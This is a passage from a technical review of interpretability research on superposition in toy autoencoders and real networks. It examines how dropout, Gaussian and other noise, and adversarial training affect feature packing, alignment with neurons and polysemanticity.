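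To measure redundancy separately, researchers could train a simple classifier, called a probe, for each of the three tasks to predict the correct answer from a random subset of the hidden neurons. They could then compare the results for dropout networks with those for clean networks of the same width and accuracy.

| Measurement on the dropout network | If redundancy crowds out features | If the network has only learned less |
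|---|---|---|
| Effective features, compared with a clean network of equal accuracy | Fewer | About the same |
| Probe accuracy using half of the neurons | Close to accuracy with all neurons | No closer than in the clean network |
| Neurons that respond to each feature | More than in the clean network | About the same |

Bereska and colleagues' explanation requires the probe results to agree with the feature counts, with redundancy rising and features disappearing in the same networks at the same dropout rates. A network with spare neurons could become more redundant without giving up any features, and the wide parity networks may have neurons to spare.

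A modified toy model could test the stricter idea of copies. Its decoder would need separate weights and at least one hidden layer, so that it could detect missing neurons and correct the signal. The features would still be known, so no SAE would be needed. Comparing this model with the standard one at the same width and dropout rate would show whether the ability to correct for damage leads to more redundancy, and whether the model represents fewer features as a result.

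## Does the kind of noise matter?

Almost all the toy-model evidence comes from dropout. Gaussian noise is just as easy to add to the hidden layer, but no published experiment seems to have done this in a ReLU-output model with more features than neurons. A symmetry argument is enough to settle whether such noise can tie features to neurons, without an experiment.

### Gaussian noise has no preferred direction

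Rotating the hidden layer of the noiseless model doesn't change its loss. This remains true with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance on every hidden neuron, at any noise level or sparsity, with or without the output ReLU.

The symmetry also applies to training. If the starting weights are Gaussian and training uses plain gradient descent, every rotated copy of a training run is as likely as the original, so over many runs the feature directions should spread evenly around the circle at any σ. An uneven spread would suggest that another part of training, such as the Adam optimiser, breaks the symmetry.

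Small changes to the noise break this symmetry. If some neurons are noisier than others, the loss is lower when features are on the quieter ones. The symmetry also fails if the noise grows with the activation. Poole and colleagues' framework includes noise of this type, which multiplies each activation by a Gaussian random factor with mean 1. If the factor's variance is r/(1 − r), the linear penalty is the same as for rescaled dropout at rate r, but the noise almost never sets an activation to zero. Training toy models with both would show whether features align with neurons because of the size of the noise or because dropout removes whole neurons.

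### How features come to share a neuron by chance

Aligning features with neurons doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron, even when there are enough neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can end up with several features by chance, because of random initialisation. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same project, works through a version without noise. Its autoencoder has tied weights and an output ReLU, like the standard toy model, but no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input has exactly one feature on, at full strength. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which is an L1 penalty. For feature i, the loss is

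(1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + c Σ_k |W_ki|

where c is the strength of the penalty.

Each feature begins with small random weights on every neuron. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same fixed rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear. As the feature's length approaches 1, the growth slows and the penalty removes larger and larger weights, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. This takes training time of order 1/c.

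Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of these collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false signal in the other's output. Both weights shrink, and at least one of the features soon loses the neuron.
- If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the ReLU sets the false signal to zero. The loss has no reason to separate the features, so both stay.

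Half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts matched this formula fairly closely. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for a layer of 256, 16 for a layer of 1,024 and 4 for a layer of 4,096. A layer would need more than 16,000 neurons before the expected number fell below one, so adding neurons is an inefficient way to eliminate polysemanticity.

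The remaining pairs are antipodal, as in the standard toy model, even though this model has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. These pairs still count as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues take from Prieto and colleagues, but not under the usual one, which requires more features than dimensions.

The post also suggests using noise to separate features that share a neuron. One could replace the neuron with two copies, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and train further. If the L1 penalty stays on, each feature should again settle on whichever copy has the larger weight for it. The noise makes that choice random, so about half of the pairs should separate at each attempt.

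### What if the features occur together?

A reader objected in a comment on the post that the result probably depends on the training data, in which two features are never on at once. If features switched on independently, as in the standard toy model, the reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, and probably none if features were on often enough and training ran long enough. The post's author agreed that the result depends on features never being on together but considered this assumption fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. They agreed that an experiment should vary how often features co-occur.

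A small example shows when each of them is likely to be right. Two features of length 1 share the first of two neurons with opposite signs, and each is on at full strength with probability p. When both are on, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. Tilting one feature towards the free neuron by an angle θ reduces this error to 2cos²θ and adds no error when only one feature is on. Without the L1 penalty, even the slightest tilt would therefore grow until the features were at right angles.

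The L1 penalty can keep the pair on a shared neuron because a small tilt θ increases the penalty in proportion to θ but reduces the rest of the loss only in proportion to θ². At a penalty strength of 0.001, features that are each on in a tenth of inputs return to the shared neuron if the tilt is below about 0.14°. For features that are each on in a thousandth of inputs, the threshold is about 11°. Randomly initialised features are hardly ever within 0.14° of a shared axis, so the objection looks right for common features. The author's reply is much more plausible for rare ones.

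In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence can instead encourage polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives that a component comes to represent two features when they are often on together, even if they aren't correlated. The autoencoder has to reconstruct its input with few active components, and using one component for both features means fewer are active. In the toy model, features that share a neuron have opposite signs, so they cancel when they occur together.

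The reader also asked why the L1 penalty was needed. The author answered that without it the hidden layer could rotate freely, so asking what a single neuron represents would mean little. By this explanation, Gaussian noise couldn't replace the penalty, because it would still let the layer rotate freely.

### Which noise can push features onto single neurons?

Lecomte and colleagues name neural noise, alongside regularisation, as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. Noise can have the same effect as the L1 penalty only if it makes the loss lower for a feature on one neuron than for one spread over several. A calculation for the ReLU-output model shows that whether it does depends on the shape of the noise.

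When a feature of length 1 is off and has a bias of −σ to block the noise, the ReLU lets through only noise larger than σ. The error therefore depends on the tails of the noise distribution as well as its variance, which is σ² however the feature is spread. With a linear decoder, only the variance would matter. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) measures how heavy the tails are. The table gives the average squared error in the feature's output as a percentage of σ².

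| Independent noise on each neuron, variance σ² | Excess kurtosis | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +σ or −σ | −2 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 3 | 12.2% | 10.2% |

Light-tailed noise therefore favours single neurons, and heavy-tailed noise favours spreading, because summing independent noise from several neurons makes it more Gaussian. If each neuron's noise has excess kurtosis κ and a feature is spread evenly over q neurons, the noise in its output has excess kurtosis κ/q. Spreading lightens tails that are heavier than Gaussian, which helps, but makes lighter tails heavier, which hurts.

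The effect occurs only when an output is below zero before the noise is added. A negative bias or a negative overlap with an active feature can cause this. If the output is exactly zero before the noise, the ReLU removes half of the squared noise for any symmetric noise distribution, and both arrangements have the same error.

Light-tailed noise could therefore push features onto single neurons, as the L1 penalty does. Some pairs of features would then share a neuron, and the ReLU would let them stay there if their weights had opposite signs. Whether the n²/(4m) count also holds would depend on how quickly the noise moves features onto single neurons, since the formula assumes that a feature usually ends up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest.

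Dropout changes from heavy-tailed to light-tailed as its rate increases. A neuron under dropout has two possible values, and the excess kurtosis of the disturbance is

(1 − 6r(1 − r)) / (r(1 − r))

The excess kurtosis of dropout noise is 5.1 at a rate of 10%, zero at about 21%, and −2 at 50%. Features should therefore lie away from the neuron axes at low rates and on them at higher rates, as they did in the two-neuron models. The crossover is also close to the 22% at which two antipodal pairs had the same loss on the axes and on the diagonals. Some of that agreement may be luck, because dropout noise is asymmetric at most rates and grows with the activations, and the kurtosis rule accounts for neither. The rule also doesn't explain why the observed threshold was nearer 50%.

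To test the rule directly, one could add each of the four types of noise in the table to the two-neuron model, at equal variance. If the rule holds, the features should align with the axes under the two light-tailed types, avoid the axes under Laplace noise, and spread evenly under Gaussian noise.

### Noise at the input

Adding noise ε to the input instead of the hidden layer gives

x' = ReLU(W^T W (x + ε) + b)

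The weights appear only as W^T W, which doesn't change when the hidden layer is rotated. So input noise can't favour the neuron axes in this model, whatever its distribution. Even dropping out whole input features would leave the hidden layer free to rotate.

Input noise does penalise packing, and more heavily than hidden noise does. With a linear decoder and independent noise of variance σ², hidden noise adds σ² Σ_i ||W_i||² to the loss, the weight-decay penalty. Input noise adds σ² Σ_i Σ_j (W_i · W_j)², which includes every overlap between features. For features of length 1 in two neurons, the added errors are:

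| Arrangement | Hidden noise | Input noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Two antipodal pairs | 4σ² | 8σ² |
| Pentagon | 5σ² | 12.5σ² |

Without superposition, the two kinds of noise add the same error, but for the pentagon, input noise adds 2.5 times as much as the other kind. With the output ReLU, zero biases and an empty input, every figure in the table halves, so the ratios stay the same. Poole and colleagues similarly concluded that Gaussian input noise pushes hidden neurons toward orthogonal weights in autoencoders generally.

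### Sparse activations from noisy training

The best-known experiments on input noise, reported in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, used a different kind of autoencoder. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer, usually of 10,000 neurons, to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones. The inputs were small photographs, or lists of 256 numbers that another network had computed from them. The encoder and decoder had separate weights, and the hidden layer had a ReLU, so the neuron axes were special even without noise.

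As the noise increased, fewer neurons were active on each input. Bricken and colleagues explain this by averaging the loss over the noise, as in the linear case, but keeping the hidden ReLU. Three effects follow:

- An active neuron passes noise on to the output, and a neuron far below its threshold passes on almost none. The loss is therefore lower if most neurons are off, and the trained neurons did develop negative biases.
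- Near the threshold, noise can switch a neuron on or off by mistake. A neuron should therefore be well below zero on most inputs and well above it when its feature is present.
- Two active neurons with similar encoder weights receive correlated noise, and their errors can add up in the output. Neurons therefore have a reason to specialise in different features.

Larger encoder weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Many neurons instead learned to detect edges or small spots at particular places in the image, much like cells in the early visual system. The activations stayed sparse after the noise was gradually removed. Sparsity also appeared with GELU and ELU, two other activation functions that are nearly flat on one side, but not with sigmoid or tanh. This fits the explanation, because sigmoid and tanh have no single "off" side.

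This mechanism can't operate in the ReLU-output model because its hidden layer is linear and has no threshold. A negative bias at the output ReLU has a similar effect, keeping noise out of the outputs for inactive features, but the hidden neurons stay active. Sparse activations also don't show that each neuron represents one feature. A neuron that is on in 2% of inputs could still respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they measured activity and looked at what neurons detect, and did not count features per neuron.

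They also tried a small three-layer GPT-2-style language model, adding noise before each MLP, the part of a layer that contains its ReLU-like neurons. When they trained with σ = 3 and then removed the noise, 6%, 2% and 13% of neurons were active in the three layers, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noisy training. Performance didn't drop significantly except at the highest noise level, σ = 8. In an image classifier, however, validation accuracy fell from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from neurons that had stopped responding to any input.

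### Noise deeper in the network

Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer of a three-layer network. During training, the weights and biases before the noise grew very large, making the activations so large that the noise hardly mattered. This can't happen with dropout, because its disturbance grows with the activations, and the toy model's tied weights also prevent it. A toy model could therefore exaggerate how much additive hidden noise changes an ordinary network, more than it would exaggerate the effect of dropout.

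Poole and colleagues compared several types of hidden noise in a network with two ReLU layers of 1,200 neurons that classified handwritten digits. The best Gaussian version made 85 test errors, compared with 110 for dropout and 154 without noise. When they pretrained autoencoders, by contrast, dropout helped and Gaussian noise hurt. All the types made the classifier's activations sparser and less correlated, with dropout producing the sparsest first layer and Gaussian noise the sparsest second. The Gaussian networks also had noise on their inputs, so we can't separate the effect of hidden noise from that of input noise in these results.

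*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later tested hidden noise in sparse autoencoders trained on a language model. It hypothesised that noise would limit how much information each component could carry and so push the autoencoder towards more general features. Instead, the noise first changed which components the autoencoder selected, and reconstruction got worse. The study used only one layer of one small model. Unlike the neurons of a toy model, the autoencoder's components already had to compete for a limited number of active places.

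### Tested and untested combinations

For the ReLU-output model itself, only dropout has experimental results. The other entries follow from symmetry or are predictions from the calculations above.

| Noise | Number of features | Alignment with neurons | Sharing of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the hidden layer | Fewer on sparse inputs (tested) | Away from the axes at low rates, onto them at high rates (tested, mainly with two neurons) | Antipodal pairs on single neurons (tested with two neurons) |
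| Equal Gaussian noise on the hidden layer | Fewer, with rare features lost first (predicted) | None (proved) | Features mixed at arbitrary angles (follows from symmetry) |
| Light-tailed noise on the hidden layer | Unknown | Onto the axes (predicted) | Pairs with opposite signs (predicted) |
| Heavy-tailed noise on the hidden layer | Unknown | Away from the axes (predicted) | Features spread over more neurons (predicted) |
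| Noise on the input | Fewer (predicted) | None (proved) | Features mixed at arbitrary angles (follows from symmetry) |

The missing count of features stored under Gaussian noise matters most for interpreting the dropout results. If Gaussian noise reduced the number of stored features as much as dropout did at the same reconstruction error, the loss of whole neurons couldn't be the main reason that models trained with dropout store fewer features.

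## Does training against worst-case perturbations have the same effect?

The disturbances so far have all been random. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to the input that makes the model's error as large as possible, and the model learns to return the right answer for the original input despite that change. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. They have since measured its effect on superposition in toy models and trained image classifiers.

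### What an attacker adds to the loss

The attacker has a budget ε, the greatest length the change δ may have. For a linear model with a single output, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the worst-case squared error in closed form. If the weights are β and the error without an attack is e, it is

(|e| + ε||β||)² = e² + 2ε|e| ||β|| + ε² ||β||²

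Random noise adds only a term like the last one, because the middle term averages to zero. The attacker chooses the sign that makes the middle term positive. This term grows in proportion to the weights even when they are tiny, so a large enough attack makes the best weights exactly zero, whereas random input noise shrinks a feature that has a neuron to itself but never removes it.

Packing more features into the same number of neurons also increases the error from worst-case perturbations more than the error from random noise. Suppose N features of length 1 share m neurons evenly, the decoder is linear, the bias is zero and no feature is on. An input change of length ε in a random direction causes an average squared error of ε²N/m, while the worst change of that length causes a squared error of ε²(N/m)².

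| Arrangement | Random change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | ε² | ε² |
| Two antipodal pairs | 2ε² | 4ε² |
| Pentagon | 2.5ε² | 6.25ε² |
| 100 features in 20 neurons | 5ε² | 25ε² |

We therefore expect adversarial training to reduce packing more than random input noise of the same size. It shouldn't align features with neurons, though, because attacking the input, like adding noise to it, leaves the hidden layer free to rotate.

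### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions using the ReLU-output model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden neurons.

To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 models on inputs ranging from fully dense to 90% sparse. They then attacked each model with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Sparser inputs produced more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With an attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed for this model, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a stronger attack that follows the gradient of the loss, vulnerability also rose with superposition but dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs.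 Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it shows that the number of stored features isn't enough to predict vulnerability.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs that the attack perturbs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to the attack.

The experiment in the other direction avoids this problem because it compares models trained at the same sparsity. New models trained for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs were less vulnerable than ordinary models and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models arranged their features very similarly to the ordinary ones, but were often more robust than their level of superposition would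 suggest.

Features per dimension is the inverse of the measure used in the dropout studies, so shorter weight vectors could lower it and the average overlap without any loss of features. The experiment also has no control with random input noise. By the linear estimate, random noise would need to be about 2.2 times as long as the attack to impose the same penalty on a model with 100 features in 20 neurons. Comparing the two kinds of training would show whether the direction of the attack matters or whether any input noise of that strength would have the same effect.

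The link from superposition to vulnerability also appears in a different task. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into a few neurons. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that the classifiers got right.

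| Hidden neurons | One class per neuron | Two per neuron | Three per neuron | Four per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave the question of how adversarial training affects the arrangement of features to future work.

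### Which features do robust models drop?

Counting dropped features can separate real losses from shrinkage. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained models of the same size and counted a feature as dropped if its length was below 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsities tested (78%, 80%, 88% and 90%), which moderate shrinkage can't explain. However, Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears there consistently. At 70% sparsity or less, both kinds of model drop most features, and at 98% or more, both keep them all.

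Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes the model abandon non-robust features. In research on image classifiers, where the term comes from, these are patterns that help predict the label but stop working after a small perturbation. But in this first experiment, all 100 features have the same distribution, so none is more fragile than the others to begin with. The interference between features packed into the same dimensions is enough to explain why the model drops some of them.

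In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 features at every sparsity, while the ordinary models dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity.

### Is the result built into the data?

The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. In Elimadi's code, a feature is on only when its random value exceeds the sparsity S, so at 90% sparsity an active feature lies between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. The average input length is then about 9.4, which gives a budget of 0.94. At 78% sparsity, the budget is about 1.36. The weak features never exceed 0.2, so the budget is at least 4.7 times as large as any of them. An active strong feature is always more than three times as large as the budget.

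Ribeiro and colleagues also derive the attack size at which the best weights become zero. For a single feature with no bias, this threshold is the feature's mean square divided by its mean, or 0.19 for a weak feature at 90% sparsity. Using clean inputs for half of the training doubles it to 0.38. For a strong feature, the threshold is 11.4. If each feature were attacked alone, any attack size between 0.38 and 11.4 would remove all the weak features and none of the strong ones.

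In the full model, the attack has one perturbation budget for all 100 inputs and may do more damage by using it on the strong features. Storing the weak features wouldn't increase the worst-case error on an empty input if every feature had its own neuron, but the layer has only 20 neurons. The linear formula gives a worst-case error of 2.25ε² when the layer stores only the 30 strong features and 25ε² when it stores all 100. At ε = 0.94, storing the weak features adds about 20 to the error on attacked inputs, or 10 to the training loss after averaging with clean inputs. Reconstructing all 70 weak features perfectly would reduce the loss by at most 0.23, because they account for 0.26% of the variance in the data.

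The output ReLU doesn't close this gap. With zero bias and no feature on, the attacker can reverse the sign of the change, so the ReLU can remove at most half of the worst-case damage. A typical output would still receive a false signal of about 0.5. A bias large enough to block this signal would also block the weak feature, whose signal is at most 0.2. Storing the weak features with short weights doesn't help either. Even near zero length, the added loss grows about ten times as fast as the saving under the linear estimate, and at least five times as fast with the ReLU.

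The choice of data therefore largely determines the 70-feature result. The result shows that a crowded model drops features much smaller than the attack, but not that adversarial training identifies fragile features in any broader sense. A more informative experiment would spread the strengths evenly between 0.2 and 6, so the cut-off could fall anywhere in that range, or keep the strengths equal and make some features fragile in another way.

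The comparison with ordinary models is also weaker than it looks, because a feature of length 0.02 counts as stored even though its own output carries only 0.04% of its value. Some of the weak features that the ordinary models "kept" may hardly have affected the output. The published code chooses a new random set of strong features on every call, so anyone repeating the experiment must generate all of a model's training data in a single call. Otherwise, features would switch between strong and weak during training.

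### The interference formula

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had higher interference than the kept ones. The paper computes interference from W W^T, where W has 20 rows and 100 columns. This gives a 20 by 20 matrix of overlaps between neurons, which can't supply a separate value for each of the 100 features. The right matrix is W^T W, which is 100 by 100. The mistake may be only in the notation, because the same formula gives the right matrix if the code stores W with 100 rows and 20 columns.

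Even with a correct matrix, Elimadi's measure of interference would be biased, because it scales every feature to length 1 before adding up its overlaps with the others. For a dropped feature, this stretches a vector shorter than 0.01 to full length, whatever direction it points in. A random direction has an average overlap of zero with the other features, whereas a feature in an antipodal pair has a total of −1 if the other features are at right angles to it. Dropped features would therefore seem to interfere more than kept ones even if interference wasn't why the model dropped them.

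Random leftover directions don't explain everything, since Elimadi reports average totals for dropped features that range from 0 to nearly 2. The higher values suggest that the leftover directions cluster together. But the measurement comes after training, when these features have almost no effect on any output. Measuring the overlaps just before the features shrink would better test whether interference causes the model to drop them.

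### Image classifiers can gain features

If the toy result held generally, adversarial training would reduce the number of features in real networks too. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this on image classifiers, counting effective features the same way as in its dropout experiment. Bereska and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), varying the number of classes from 2 to 10, network width and attack strength. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

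The direction of the effect depended on the task and the network:

| Setting | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rose, up to double |
| Three classes | Often rose under moderate attacks, then fell under stronger ones |
| Ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 neurons | Fell, whatever the number of classes |
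| One hidden layer with 512 neurons | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Rose, up to four times |

The results shifted towards losing features on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simpler data sets. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its normal width, the rise in the late layers disappeared. They propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network already short of capacity drops them. Some results don't fit this account. For example, two-class networks sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones.

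Their summary for a whole network also gives more weight to layers with more parameters. The last two of ResNet-18's four main stages hold about 94% of its parameters, so the overall trend with width mostly reflects the late layers rather than the early ones, where the counts fell.

These results limit how far the toy result applies, because the toy model can't show the rise. Its features are its 100 inputs, so training can only keep or drop them. It also has to reconstruct every input with only 20 neurons. An image classifier only has to return the right label, and it can learn new combinations of pixels that are harder for an attacker to disturb. A toy model could allow for this if it had to classify its inputs and had several sources of evidence for each class, as in Stevinson and colleagues' task. Adversarial training at different widths would then show whether spare neurons let the model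 add features.

Dropout lowered the number of effective features in the parity networks, more steeply in the narrow ones, while adversarial training raised it in wide image classifiers. Nobody has tried both methods on the same networks and tasks, so the difference could come from the kind of perturbation or from the task.

### Different measures of superposition

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 and reached a different conclusion. They used networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of several strengths on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations, with 8, 16 or 32 components active at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, because an autoencoder with a fixed number of active components should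 do worse when more features are present.

Both findings could be correct. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the proposal by Bereska and colleagues would predict a loss of features on ImageNet and a possible gain on CIFAR-10. But the two studies also measured different things, and either measure can change while the number of features stays the same.

Reconstruction error can fall if a layer's activations become simpler in some other way, such as varying mainly along a few directions. The number of effective features can rise if activity spreads more evenly over the same components. For example, if one component has half of the total activation and 100 others share the rest equally, the count is 20. If all 101 had equal shares, it would be 101. This fivefold rise involves no new features and is larger than any in ResNet-18.

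Bereska and colleagues combined counts from clean and attacked images when they estimated the overall trends. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack increased the number of active components in ResNet-18's last stage from 126 to 351 per input, so attacked images could raise the count even if adversarial training hadn't added any features. Reporting the trends for clean images alone would avoid this problem.

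Results from a language model are closer to those of Gorton and Lewis. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, one with attacks on its word embeddings (the robust model) and one without. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something, 1,196 autoencoder components were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Both models solved the task more than 99% of the time, so poor performance doesn't explain the difference. However, a count of components active on one task doesn't show how many features the whole layer holds.

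Applying both effective features and reconstruction error to the same networks would help settle the disagreement. Adversarially trained toy models are the natural place to start, because their weights give the true number of stored features. Bereska and colleagues validated effective features on toy models trained without attacks, but nobody has checked whether either measure still tracks the true number after adversarial training. If one doesn't, its results for ResNet-18 would be less credible.

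## How far do the toy results carry over to real networks?

Dropout can shape a network's features only if developers use it in training, and most developers of large language models no longer do. The toy results are therefore more relevant to older models than to the ones interpretability researchers now most want to understand.

### Dropout in current language models

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace how dropout rates have fallen since 2012, when the first work on the method used 0.5.

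| Network | Dropout rate in training |
|---|---|
| Pona's toy models | 0.15 and 0.4 |
| Original transformer (2017) | Up to 0.3 |
| BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (2018–2020) | 0.1 |
| Llama (2023) | None reported |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | None |

The last row comes from *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to pretraining the model, which describes leaving out dropout as normal for the whole Nemotron family. NVIDIA's configuration code for DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, also sets the attention dropout rate to 0 by default, though this doesn't show how DeepSeek trained the model.

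Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, quotes a likely explanation from the researcher Sebastian Raschka. Dropout helped prevent networks from memorising examples they saw hundreds of times. Language models usually see each text only once, so they have little chance to overfit.

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and two sizes of the language model Pythia with rates of up to 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Higher rates did more harm, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training still hurt. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a small recurrent network reached a validation loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it.

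Superposition in a model trained without dropout can't be a response to dropout. Even in GPT-2, the effect on packing was probably modest. By the earlier estimate for wide layers, dropout at rate r raises interference about as much as removing a fraction r of the neurons. This fraction is 10% for GPT-2 and 40% at Pona's higher rate.

Dropout may become more common again. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that computing power is growing faster than the supply of data, so developers increasingly train on the same text many times, which brings back overfitting. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tests dropout in the continued pretraining of SmolLM3, an open language model. Developers can also add dropout after pretraining. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) notes that dropout is often off in models such as Qwen2.5,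 and turns it back on as a source of randomness when training models to reason.

### Many layers and nonlinear neurons

Transformers that use dropout often apply it in a different place from the toy model. A transformer is a stack of layers that all read from one shared vector, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. The original transformer and GPT-2 apply dropout to each layer's output just before adding it. A dropped coordinate therefore loses that layer's contribution but keeps what the other layers have added.

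A deep network can protect a feature from dropout in a way the toy model can't, by writing it in several layers. Suppose L layers each write an equal share of a feature in the same direction, with independent dropout masks. Each share has 1/L² of the variance that dropout would cause if one layer wrote the whole feature, so the total variance is 1/L as large. Four layers would cut the variance to a quarter without using any more dimensions of the residual stream, but all four would have to compute the same feature. Dropout might therefore lead a deep network to write features repeatedly, whereas a toy model would store fewer of them.

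There is some evidence that noise in training makes layers less dependent on each other. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports more than 2,400 pretraining runs that dropped whole layers instead of neurons, on models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. The average dropout rate in training predicted how well the finished model worked with layers skipped. But a model could tolerate skipped layers whether it stored many features or few.

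Redundancy across layers also appears without dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation across several model families after removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. This compensation was only partial, and on some prompts it overshot. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations and needs no stored copy of anything. Finding redundancy in a model therefore does not show that dropout caused it.

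The toy model's hidden layer is also linear, unlike the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks. In Pona's two-neuron models, each neuron carried an antipodal pair, with one feature represented by positive values and the other by negative values. A neuron with a ReLU can't do this, because its output can't be negative. If dropout pushed features onto single neurons in a ReLU layer, it might leave only one feature per neuron and reduce packing more than it does in the toy model. Many newer language models use gated neurons, which multiply two signals and can have negative outputs, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

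A nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions even without dropout, so the toy results on orientation are more relevant to the residual stream, which is linear. In the toy models, features aligned with the axes only at dropout rates much higher than GPT-2's 0.1. At GPT-2's rate, the results predict that features point away from the axes, so they give little reason to expect that dropout made GPT-2's individual neurons easier to interpret.

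In other respects the toy model seems to resemble real networks. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions from different random seeds. The connections the task required were positive in every model, but those caused by interference were unrelated from one model to the next. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model. The resemblance was closer when training stopped early, and the toy model needed separate encoder and decoder weights to reproduce another property of the language model. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these results with low confidence, and their models had no dropout.

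### Correlated features

The dropout experiments on toy models leave out correlated features, which are common in real data. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder for Wikipedia text, interference from related words can supply most of a word's signal. The model recovered almost none of "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but explained more than half of the word's variance in ordinary passages. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the output for "Beatles" low.

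Such arrangements were more common in models with a narrow hidden layer or weight decay. Storing every feature at full length takes about one unit of squared weight per feature. If the data vary mainly along m directions, storing only those directions takes about m units, however many features share them. In the linear model, Gaussian noise on the hidden layer acts like weight decay, so it should also favour shared directions.

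A small example shows that dropout should do the same. Take a linear layer with two neurons and no biases, and two equally common features that are each either 0 or 1. Let a be the probability that one is on when the other is on. The layer can store the sum of the features with squared strength s and their difference with squared strength d. If the weights spread evenly over both neurons, the loss is proportional to

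(1 + a)(1 − s)² + (1 − a)(1 − d)² + (λ/2) [(1 + a)s + (1 − a)d] (s + d)

where λ is r/(1 − r) as before. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction error, and the third is the error from dropout. Without dropout, storing the difference lowers the loss unless the features always occur together. With dropout, the best value of d is zero once

a ≥ 1 − r/(2 − r)

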